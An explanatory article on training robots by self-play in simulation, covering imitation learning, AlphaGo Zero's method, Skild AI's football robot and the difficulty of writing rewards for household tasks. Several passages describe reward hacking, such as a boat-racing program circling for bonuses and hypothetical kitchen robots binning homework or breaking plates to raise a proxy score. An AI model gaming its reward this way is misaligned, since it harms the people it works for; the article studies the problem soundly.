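# Self-play in simulation for physical robots: exceeding human skill, and the problem of tasks without a score

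## Copying people, learning from a score, and self-play

Self-play in simulation trains a robot's control program by having it practise against copies of itself inside a computer model of the physical world. Engineers then load the trained program onto a real robot. Supporters of this method want robots that do physical work better than people can, and they doubt that robots can reach that level by copying people. Much depends on whether the task comes with a score. The rules of football supply one for a robot that has to score goals, but nothing supplies one for a robot that has to tidy a kitchen after dinner.

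Both robots need a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions and writes it π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x. The state is the situation at one moment. For the football robot, it includes the angles of its joints and the positions of the ball and the opponent. An action is a set of commands to the motors for the next fraction of a second.

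For most physical skills, nobody can write this rule down. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, compares programming a robot with telling someone how to play the violin, where even an expert's instructions are little more than a starting point and the student still has to practise. The same problem applies to the smallest parts of a chore. A robot that cannot yet pick up a knife cannot follow the instruction "first pick up the knife", and people cannot explain how they do it themselves. So engineers have the policy learn from recordings of people, from a score, or from a mixture of the two.

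### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. Boston Dynamics' *can football teach a robot to move*, which describes how the company trains its humanoid robot Atlas, lists three sources of demonstrations: video, motion capture (cameras that track a person's moving body) and teleoperation (a person driving the robot by remote control).

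Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is close to fitting a curve through points. Engineers collect pairs, each made of a state x and the action u that the person took in it. They choose a network with adjustable parameters, and a loss ℓ that measures how far the policy's action lies from the person's. Then they adjust the parameters until the total

ℓ(π(x₁), u₁) + ℓ(π(x₂), u₂) + ℓ(π(x₃), u₃) + …

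is as small as they can make it. Suppose that the person, with a hand above a dirty mug, took it by the handle. A policy that reaches for the rim incurs a loss at that point, and training pulls it towards the handle.

The sum measures agreement with the person, not whether the kitchen ended up tidy, so a policy that repeats the person's fumbles gets a better total than one that avoids them. Behaviour cloning also has a well-known weakness, which Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift. When a robot runs a cloned policy, small errors accumulate until it reaches states that the demonstrations never covered. For example, it might set the mug down a little too near the edge of the worktop, and the mug might start to tip, which a careful demonstrator never let happen. One remedy is to let the robot act, ask the expert what to do in the states it reached, and add the answers to the training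 data.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is the number that the training process gives for what happened, and it is the only thing that the process maximises. At every step the robot observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new state. A single reward matters less than the sum over a whole attempt, which Gammelli and colleagues write as

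V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. If a goal is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.99, then a goal after 10 steps adds about 0.90 to the sum and a goal after 100 steps adds about 0.37, so training favours the quicker goal.

In one common family of methods, the robot makes many attempts with some randomness in its actions. The training process adds up the reward from each attempt, then adjusts the network's parameters so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely and actions from low-scoring attempts less likely. Because no teacher marks particular actions as right, the policy can find moves that no person has shown it, but learning is also slow. If the robot scores after two hundred small movements, it gets a single reward of 1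 at the end, and the training process has to work out which movements helped. A robot that cannot stand never scores, so its reward is always 0 and doesn't indicate how to improve. Engineers therefore often add a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate behaviour such as staying upright.

### Playing against oneself

A football robot needs an opponent to practise against. The policy eventually beats an unchanging opponent every time and then has little left to learn from it, while against a far stronger one it never scores. Self-play avoids both problems by using the policy as its own opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In outline, engineers freeze a copy of the current policy and have the policy play many matches against it. Reinforcement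 learning makes the actions that led to wins more likely, and a copy of the improved policy becomes the next opponent. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of other uses for game-playing methods, the benefit is that the policy always faces an opponent of comparable skill, which improves as training goes on. League play is a variant that adds opponents trained in other ways, so that a policy cannot succeed just by learning to beat its own style of play.

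Football between two sides is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If each robot's reward is its own goals minus its opponent's, a 3–1 win gives the winner +2 and the loser −2. The two copies of the policy cannot both earn more by cooperating, so a policy has to outplay its opponent to raise its reward.

A robot clearing a kitchen worktop has no opponent. Some researchers still use "self-play" for tasks with a single player, but *Beyond Games* finds that they mean different things by it. The review uses "self-competition" when a program only tries to beat its own earlier result, and keeps "self-play" for settings with more than one player. The narrower sense is the useful one, because even if the robot clears the worktop faster than it did yesterday, someone still had to decide to measure success by speed.

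### Why the practice happens in a simulator

A simulator is a program that calculates how the robot's body, the ball and the ground would move. One reason to use it is that a robot learning by trial and error has to try bad actions, which *Robo-Football From Simulation to Reality* notes can damage expensive hardware. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, a survey of how robot hands learn, also call frequent random interaction with the real world hazardous and costly. In a real kitchen, the kitchen robot would break many dishes, and somebody would have to put the dirty ones back in place after every failed attempt, whereas a simulator resets the scene at once.

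The other reason is the amount of practice a simulator allows. Simulated time can run faster than real time, and many copies of the robot can practise side by side while a single policy learns from all of them. At ordinary speed, 365 copies gather a year of experience in a day. Tech Times' *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026), a trade-press report, gives about that ratio for training one football trick. A simulator also holds the exact position of every object, which makes some rewards trivial to compute, such as one for getting the ball across the line.

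The last step is sim-to-real transfer, in which a physical robot runs a policy trained in a simulator. A simulator only approximates friction, the bounce of a ball and the delay in a motor, and a policy can come to depend on these approximations. Gammelli and colleagues warn of this problem when a robot builds a model of its surroundings from data and learns from that model. They say the policy may exploit the model's errors to collect high rewards, and then fail badly.

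### A score for football and none for the kitchen

The true objective is what matters to the people who want the task done, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy reward is a measurable reward used in its place.

In football, the score is close to what people want, because people who want a football robot do want it to score goals, and the rules already define a goal. A program can count goals for and against, read the clock and check whether the ball left the pitch. It would miss a tackle that hurts the other player, a running style that wears out the robot's knees in a week, or ninety minutes of play that nobody would want to watch. Those omissions matter, and designers could write penalties for some of them.

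For the kitchen robot, a program could count the objects on the worktop, the plates in the dishwasher, the breakages and the minutes taken. It could not tell from these measurements whether the sheet of paper by the kettle is rubbish or a child's homework, whether the pan in the sink is dirty or soaking on purpose, or whether the owner will find the salt tomorrow. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each object that leaves the worktop, and ten objects are on it. With γ at 0.99, a robot that drops one object into the bin at every step collects a discounted total of about 9.5. A robot that takes five steps to carry each object to its proper cupboard collects about 7.7, so the proxy reward favours throwing the objects away.

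### The imitation ceiling and the specification problem

The imitation ceiling is the claimed limit by which a policy trained on human data performs no better than the humans who supplied it. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a post by the robotics company Skild AI about its football robot, says that models that learn first from human data are "capped at human capability". The reasoning is that behaviour cloning counts any departure from the person's actions as error, even when the departure is an improvement. The limit can also be lower than ordinary human skill when people demonstrate a task through a remotely controlled robot. Most people can carry a plate of small tomatoes across a kitchen, but *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes this as a task at which skilled operators consistently fail when controlling a robot remotely, so the recordings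 contain few successes or none. The ceiling has not been proved for every method called imitation learning. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025), for instance, adds exploration to imitation in order to outperform the expert.

The specification problem is the difficulty of writing or learning a reward that, when maximised, gives what people want. The kitchen robot with its bin is a small example. Gammelli and colleagues call reward design very challenging in practice, and note that methods which maximise a reward can exploit it in ways its designer never intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores highly on the proxy reward but does badly on the true objective. More practice does not help, because it makes the policy better at collecting whatever reward it has. Designers can add a penalty for binning homework, then another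 for emptying the soaking pan, but they have to think of each case beforehand. The alternative is to learn the reward with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements or task recordings to output a reward. The specification problem is then whether the network has learned the right reward.

These two difficulties are hard to solve together because a demonstration supplies both a standard of skill and unspoken information about what is acceptable. The standard includes how fast the person cleared the table and how steadily they held the glass. The person who tidied the kitchen also left the homework alone, did not stack the wet pan on the bread and kept the knives away from the edge, but probably could not have listed those rules if asked. Someone who wants a robot to exceed human skill would like to drop the standard and keep the unspoken information, but throwing out the recordings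 loses both.

People can know what to avoid in a task without having the skill to do it. Song and colleagues observe that operators who cannot carry the tomatoes by controlling the robot can immediately say what goes wrong, such as the plate tilting too far or the grip shifting too abruptly. But a recording has no labels to separate the skill from the knowledge of what to avoid. Gammelli and colleagues say that a central challenge of imitation learning is picking out which parts of the expert's behaviour are worth copying. If the demonstrator always wiped the table with the left hand, the reason could be a hygiene rule or a sore right wrist.

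### Three questions that often run together

The claim that a robot "learned by itself to beat people" runs together answers to three separate questions.

In self-play, the policy and its opponents generate the experience, so the policy can improve without anyone recording more football. Earlier training may still have used human data. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) notes that Skild AI's football robot went through drills based on human reference movements before its self-play stage.

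A robot that learns by self-play gets better at collecting its reward. AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, was rewarded for winning, which was its whole purpose. The football robot's reward matches its purpose nearly as well. But if the kitchen robot is rewarded for empty worktops, it could practise for a simulated century without any human data and become superb at emptying them, yet still not tidy the kitchen the way people want.

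Skill gained in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. A kick that works on simulated grass may miss on wet turf. Go programs don't have this problem, because a move on a screen is the same move on a wooden board. Even perfect transfer doesn't correct a wrong reward. If a kitchen robot's reward teaches it to throw away homework in simulation, it will throw away real homework too.

People who work on these robots disagree about where the difficulty lies. Some think self-play removes the human limit, and that robots will pass human skill as programs did in board games. Others think the real obstacle is that most useful tasks have no score, which self-play does not supply. A third group thinks a network can learn such a score from people's judgements and recordings. The disagreement depends on five questions: how far human skill limits imitation, what the robots that have beaten people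 were trained on, whether wins in a simulator carry over to the real world, what self-play does outside two-sided contests, and whether anyone can turn a task without a score into a game.

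## The view that self-play takes robots past human skill

The case for self-play begins with the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, described in *Nature* in 2017, was trained without any human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

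The main precedent for people who want robots to exceed human skill is *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, in which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data may limit how well the systems trained on it perform. The argument applies to robots at least as strongly. Records of a great many Go games already existed, whereas people have to produce most robot demonstrations specifically for training. A humanoid's motors and joints also differ from a person's muscles and joints, so its best way of kicking a ball may be one that no person could demonstrate.

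### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input s is the current board together with the recent history of the game, and it has two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The list p gives a probability for each move the player could make. The number v predicts the result, with +1 if the player whose turn it is wins and −1 if that player loses. Training starts from random parameters, so neither output is useful at first.

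The program does not simply play the move with the highest p. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores ways the game could continue. In training, the search made 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current board and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds the resulting v to its records for every move along the line. For each move, these records hold the number of visits N and the average value Q of the positions that followed. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

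Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The added term is large for moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search increasingly favours moves that turn out well.

Suppose a player has only two moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After nine simulations, the search has tried A eight times, with an average value of −0.4, and B once, with a value of 0.3. If k is 1, A scores −0.4 + 0.9 × 3/9 = −0.1 and B scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.45. The next simulation therefore follows B, although the network gave A the higher probability. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the search assigns it a probability of 0.75 and A 0.25. The program uses these new probabilities, called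 π, to choose its move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks at random in proportion to π to vary the games, and after that it plays the most-visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities before each search, so that the search still tries moves with a low p.

The program plays both sides in this way until both pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The rules determine the winner, and every position in the game then receives a label z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

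l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. For a player who went on to win, a prediction of −0.2 gives 1.44 and a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.25. The term −π·log p measures how badly the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example with two moves, it starts at about 1.75 and falls to its minimum of about 0.56 when p equals π. The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

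The network learns which moves are good from the search, without human instruction. The search plays better than the network alone because it examines the positions that the network's suggested moves lead to. Training the network on the search's results improves both its suggestions and its evaluations of positions, so the next search produces a better π for the network to learn from. The results of finished games keep this loop directed at winning, because v is trained to match who won.

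Silver and colleagues measured how much the search adds using Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead should win about 75% of games. After 40 days of training in a longer run, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability. Even at that stage, the search was far stronger than the network trained on its results.

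A training update can still make the network worse, so the designers had each new version play 400 games against the best one so far. They used the new version to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of those 400 games.

### What the program achieved without human games

The first run lasted about three days, in which AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months. The 100–0 match took place after 72 hours, with the same two-hour time limits as the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48 spread over many machines.

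That match alone doesn't show that human data was the problem, since the two programs also had different networks and different kinds of search. For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict experts' moves from records of human games. This network played better at first, and it predicted human professionals' moves and the results of their games more accurately than the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

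This is good evidence for one part of the imitation ceiling. The human-trained network was trained to predict people's moves and did so well, but beyond some point, matching human moves more often was no longer associated with winning more. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

The way AlphaGo Zero's play developed supports them. After 3 hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned to keep groups of stones alive and to build influence over the board. It rediscovered several *joseki*, the corner sequences that professionals study, and later came to prefer variants that were previously unknown. Human players learn the "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, near the start, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

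The 40-day run used a larger network and produced 29 million games. In its final match, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it had started from human games and used hand-built features. The result fits the view that starting from human games limited Master, although the match cannot separate the effect of those games from that of the hand-built features.

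AlphaGo Master also complicates the view. It began by copying people and then trained by self-play, and earlier in 2017 it had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. The Go results suggest that imitation alone limits a program, not that starting with human data prevents later training from exceeding human skill. This matters for robots because few engineers would want to start a humanoid from random movements if they could avoid it.

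### Games with hidden information

Go players take turns and see the whole board, whereas a football robot has to act at the same time as its opponent, without knowing what the opponent will do next. Two more recent game programs suggest that self-play can handle this kind of uncertainty.

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when one of their own pieces fights it. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the game from scratch by self-play. One network learned to set up the pieces, another learned to move them, and the result of each game trained both. A third network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, which was possible because the simulator has a record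 of those pieces and can supply the right answers afterwards.

Hidden information makes self-play less stable. If bluffing with weak pieces wins, training makes bluffs more common. Because the policy plays against itself, it then learns to attack suspected bluffs, so bluffing stops working and becomes rare, which makes it effective again. Training can repeat this cycle without making progress. Sokota and colleagues damp the cycle with regularisation, which limits how strongly the policy favours particular choices. They use strong regularisation and large updates early in training, then reduce both together.

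Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The conditions favoured Niemeijer in one respect, because the games were spread over three weeks, which gave him time to look for weaknesses in a program he knew would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial work on the game had cost millions and still fell short of the best human players.

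The second program plays Generals.io, an online war game in which both players move at once and see only the area around their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it without human games (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their method is closer than AlphaGo Zero's to the way engineers usually train robots. It has no tree search, and it makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the only opponent was the current policy. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months of public play.

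Two of the three researchers had built an earlier Generals.io program that began by copying human experts' games and had extra rewards for intermediate progress. It reached only the top 25 of the public ranking. The newer program's faster simulator and different network may explain some of the improvement, so the comparison is weaker than the one in Go.

Rewarding wins and losses was not enough to get the training started, however. Players win by capturing the opponent's base, and a policy that moves at random almost never reaches a base at least 17 steps away. Straka and colleagues started with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart, and moved them further apart each time the policy could win at least 60% of games against a random player. This made the early games easier to finish without changing the reward. A humanoid that cannot yet stand is even less likely to win by moving at random.

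### What self-play needs from the game

The game programs show why self-play appeals to people who build robots. With self-play, the amount of training data is limited only by computing time. A person who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Self-play also trains a policy on the states that its own errors produce, which a demonstrator's recordings lack.

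Self-play also keeps the opponent evenly matched, since a policy that plays a recent copy of itself wins about half the time at every stage of training. Even matches are more informative. The result of a match between equals provides 1 bit of information, compared with an average of about 0.08 bits when one side wins 99 times in 100.

Self-play also keeps giving a policy stronger opponents. Once a policy has copied a set of demonstrations perfectly, its loss no longer drives any change. In self-play, a new trick that wins matches soon turns up in the opponent as well, and the policy needs something better to win again. In two-player zero-sum games, mathematical guarantees give some support to the hope that this process leads to strong play, though people have since defeated superhuman Go programs with unusual tactics. The win rate in training stays near half whether both sides are excellent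 or both are poor, so DeepMind had to test new networks against old ones and against other programs to see whether they were improving.

All of these benefits depend on features that Go has and many physical tasks lack. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero received, which they say someone would have to replace for the program to learn another game. The main item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which the program uses to work out the legal moves, the position that follows each move and the winner.

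Exact rules also give the program a perfect simulator. It can compute the board after any sequence of twenty moves as accurately as after one. Straka and colleagues checked their Generals.io simulator by replaying 10,000 games from the public server, and the simulated board matched the real one in every cell on every turn. No simulator of a humanoid could pass a test like this. Sokota and colleagues expect their own method to work on problems where people can build fast, accurate simulators.

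Finally, a program can compute the result of a game of Go. However, the scoring rules that people use do not give a well-defined result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, which may well happen when an untrained program plays itself. DeepMind therefore trained with a scoring method that works on any final board, then returned to Chinese rules for the test matches. The change did little harm because the two methods reward almost the same play, and it was easy to make because people already agreed on what winning at Go means.

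Football shares some of these features. It has a clear result, and a computer can apply most of its rules. But there is no perfect simulator for it, so the skill a policy learns in simulation has to transfer to a real floor and a real ball.

### Skild AI's football robot

Skild AI set out to show that self-play can still work after that change. In August 2026 the company introduced S1, a general-purpose robot model that can attempt an unfamiliar task after seeing a demonstration of it. S1 is first trained on videos of people, recordings from gloves, simulation and remote control of robots. Skild AI believes that such data limits robots to human skill, and it expects a later stage of self-play to remove that limit. On 23 September 2026 it published its football experiment as the first result.

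Skild AI places the experiment in a line that runs from AlphaGo through AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which learned Dota 2. The company says that interest in self-play then faded because AI developers found a simpler method, training models on problems whose answers a program can check. It wants to revive self-play for robots. This history slightly simplifies how the earlier programs learned. Straka and colleagues note that OpenAI Five used no human demonstrations but relied on many hand-designed rewards in addition to the final result.

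In the self-play stage, S1 played against recent versions of itself, and its only objective was to score. The matches took place in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's simulator. According to Skild AI, the policy could barely walk in its first few simulated months. By what the company calls college age, it had learned to get up after a fall, and eventually it could dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. Nobody wrote a reward for these skills. The policy learned them because they helped it score, much as AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences because they helped it win.

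After 140 simulated years of play, Skild AI loaded the policy onto a humanoid robot and filmed it playing. Humanoids Daily identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and reports that S1 sends a new set of joint angles 50 times a second. At that rate, 140 years of play produces about 220 billion sets of commands, far more than people could supply by driving a robot remotely. The company says the robot can play against people as well as other robots. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* that passing and coordination have begun to appear in early games with four players.

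If these reports are accurate, the experiment supports an important part of the view. A policy that practised against itself in an imperfect simulator learned several skills that no one had rewarded separately, and at least some of them worked on a real robot. AlphaGo Zero's results in Go could not have shown this, because the program had no physical body to control.

Humans helped more than the phrase "a single objective" suggests. Before self-play, the policy trained on human-referenced drills for kicking the ball and dribbling at different speeds and in different directions. Each drill had its own reward, according to Humanoids Daily. The drills also make Skild AI's account of the early months harder to interpret. A policy that had already learned to dribble should have been able to walk, unless the 140 years include the drills or the first matches disrupted what it had learned. Neither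 Skild AI nor Humanoids Daily says which explanation is correct.

S1 therefore resembles AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero, since it started from human examples and then improved through self-play. A system trained this way can still exceed human skill, as Master's 60–0 record shows, but it is hard to tell how much the self-play contributed. DeepMind could measure this because it trained a comparison network on human games and played it against the self-play network. Skild AI could similarly play its final policy against the version from just after the drills, or against one that had skipped them, but it has published no such comparison.

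Skild AI has not published match results either. Its announcement includes video of a match but no score, number of matches or rate of falls. In the announcement, Skild AI does not claim that the robot plays as well as a person, and it says that existing robot football is still far below human level. The claim that robots will far exceed human capability is a prediction about later work. Other physical robots have beaten people at particular sports and tasks, but Skild AI's experiment is not yet an example of this.

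The computing power and time that the training took are also unclear. Humanoids Daily found no figures for either, or for the number of matches that ran in parallel. The 140 years could have come from a thousand simulated robots running at ordinary speed for 51 days, or from a hundred thousand running for half a day. Without these figures, other groups cannot judge whether they could repeat the experiment or how much more computing power and time a harder task would need. Humanoids Daily reported that a detailed account of the training and of the transfer to the robot was due in a later instalment. Neither that account nor any match scores seem to have appeared in the days after the announcement.

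Video is weak evidence of how reliably a robot performs, as Skild AI itself argues. *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, the company's post from the same month about putting robots to work for customers, points out that successful clips from robots with 5% and 99% accuracy can look identical, because a company can keep filming until something works. In Skild AI's own kitchen experiments, the robot took a week to cook its first egg, and the team needed another two months to make it work reliably with different eggs and setups. By this standard, the football video shows that the robot can make these moves, but not how often it succeeds.

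Skild AI regards football as a testbed for a general method. It says it is already applying self-play to everyday robot tasks, and it asks what will happen when it runs the process for orders of magnitude longer in a virtual construction site, factory or home. In its next release, it plans to study larger teams on problems ranging from handling objects together to navigating a city. The company could state the goal of football in one word, but it has not said what goal a robot would pursue in a virtual home or who its opponent would be.

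## The view that the missing score is the main obstacle

The rules of football defined the objective for Skild AI's robot, but somebody would have to choose an objective for a robot in a virtual home. On this view, choosing the objective is harder than getting past the limits of human demonstrations, and self-play does not help with choosing.

The argument rests on four claims. Self-play makes a policy better at whatever its score measures. Most useful physical tasks have no score that captures what people want. When a score is incomplete, stronger training makes its omissions matter more. And human demonstrations carry unspoken limits on behaviour, which developers lose when they drop the demonstrations to exceed human skill. If all four are true, we should expect self-play in a virtual kitchen to produce a robot that scores extremely well but doesn't do quite what people want. The evidence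 is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Practice improves whatever the score measures

AlphaGo Zero learned only from the results of its games, so if DeepMind had swapped the labels for winning and losing, the same procedure would have made the program excellent at losing. A program can also learn to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

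Supporters of self-play can answer that a simple score often rewards skills it doesn't measure directly. Skild AI's robot, for example, learned to get up after a fall because that helped it score goals. But this works only when a mistake lowers the score later. A robot that falls scores fewer goals. If a kitchen robot is scored on the number of dishes it clears, breaking a plate doesn't lower its score, while carrying plates carefully can, because it takes time.

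In an example with invented numbers, a robot's proxy reward is the number of dishes it clears in an evening, but the true objective gives 10 for each dish cleared and −150 for each breakage.

| Policy | Dishes cleared (proxy reward) | Breakages | Value on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Fast | 30 | 1 | 150 |
| Reckless | 40 | 3 | −50 |

The fast policy scores higher than the slow one on the proxy, 30 to 20, but the slow one is better for the owner, 200 to 150. Training on this proxy therefore pushes the robot from the slow policy towards the fast one. If the robot then finds the reckless policy, its proxy reward rises again, but the owner is worse off than with no robot.

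### How hard it is to write the score

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for each breakage, but the designer then has to decide how many cleared dishes make up for one broken plate. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark by Michael Littman and colleagues about how hard it is to choose a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

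Nobody seems to have counted how many useful physical tasks have an adequate score, so the claim that most lack one is a judgement. Some tasks clearly have one. A robot that plugs in cables can test whether current flows, and a racing car has its lap time. The claim is more plausible for work in homes and on public roads, where a robot affects many things that its designer did not plan to measure.

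Driving is a good test because many specialists have tried to write a reward for it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for particular journeys.

Almost anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. This can happen when the reward for the distance covered before the collision is larger than the penalty for the collision.

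Knox and colleagues then added a third journey, a successful trip, and calculated how often a policy could crash before the reward favoured leaving the car parked. If G is the total reward for a journey, the break-even probability p of a successful trip satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose that staying parked earns 0, a successful trip of 10 km earns 1 and a crash halfway earns −9. Then p is 0.9, and driving earns more on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. At the break-even point, the car completes nine trips for each one that ends in a crash, so it crashes once every 95 km.

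By this measure, none of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. Even the strictest still favoured driving when the policy crashed at about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for such a teenager.

The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and the nine rewards came from research projects, not from cars on sale. One was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads. Designers also have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low, because every policy crashes often early in training and a heavy penalty can teach the car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

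These errors are easy to correct once noticed, because a program can detect a collision and a designer can quickly raise the penalty for it. The review is therefore better evidence that experts overlook flaws in their rewards than that nobody can write a good reward for driving. But few driving failures are as conspicuous as a crash. Knox and colleagues list many other concerns that a full reward would have to weigh, including passenger comfort, wear on the car, traffic law and the interests of cyclists and nearby residents. They found no established method for judging whether one reward reflects these concerns better than another.

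The way the researchers chose their rewards is also a problem. All eight teams that explained their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy behaved well enough. This process fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so nobody has checked whether the reward still works when a team later trains for a thousand times longer.

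At least 13 of the 19 publications also included shaping rewards, such as one for staying near the centre of the lane or one for not changing lanes. These rewards discourage a driver from changing lanes even when a pedestrian needs more room. Even small shaping rewards can do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an environment in which an agent earns a large reward M for reaching the real goal, then has to wait a very long time before trying again. The designer mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate point. If M is 100 and each full cycle takes 1,000 steps, reaching the goal repeatedly earns about 0.1 per step, while standing at the intermediate point earns 5 per step. Similarly, a small reward for holding a dish could teach a kitchen robot to stand still holding a plate. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policies unchanged,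 and Knox and colleagues recommend them, but none of the eight closely examined papers with shaping rewards discussed such a guarantee.

### Tasks that some rewards cannot express

A designer who knows exactly what counts as doing a task well may still be unable to express it as a reward, depending on what the reward can take into account. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task, in which the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events that policies produce. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

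One of their examples can be adapted to a kitchen. Suppose the owner wants the plates in one cupboard and the cups in the other, but does not mind which goes where. The reward gives a fixed amount for each placement: a for plates on the left, b for plates on the right, c for cups on the left and d for cups on the right. The two acceptable arrangements earn a + d and b + c. The two unacceptable ones, with everything in the same cupboard, earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable arrangements cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

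The difficulty disappears if the state includes the contents of the cupboards, because the reward for putting away a cup can then depend on where the plates are. Many failures of this kind can be fixed in the same way, by giving the reward access to more of the past. The theorem therefore gives the argument only modest support. It also covers only deterministic policies in settings with finitely many states and actions.

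Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. To use it, the designer has to start from a full description of the task, such as the complete set of acceptable policies, which nobody could write down for a kitchen. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. This is a greater problem for household robots, because a reward that suits one kitchen may be wrong for another.

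### What stronger training does to an incomplete score

A rough score may be good enough as long as training finds only a few policies. In the dish example, the correct penalty for a breakage is 15 dishes. Suppose the designer guesses 11. The slow policy then scores 20, the fast one 19 and the reckless one 7, so the slow policy wins, as it should. But longer training might find a policy that clears 32 dishes and breaks one. It would score 21 and beat the slow policy, although its true value is only 17.

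Skalse and colleagues turned this kind of reversal into a definition. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect, and T(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can make the true result worse.

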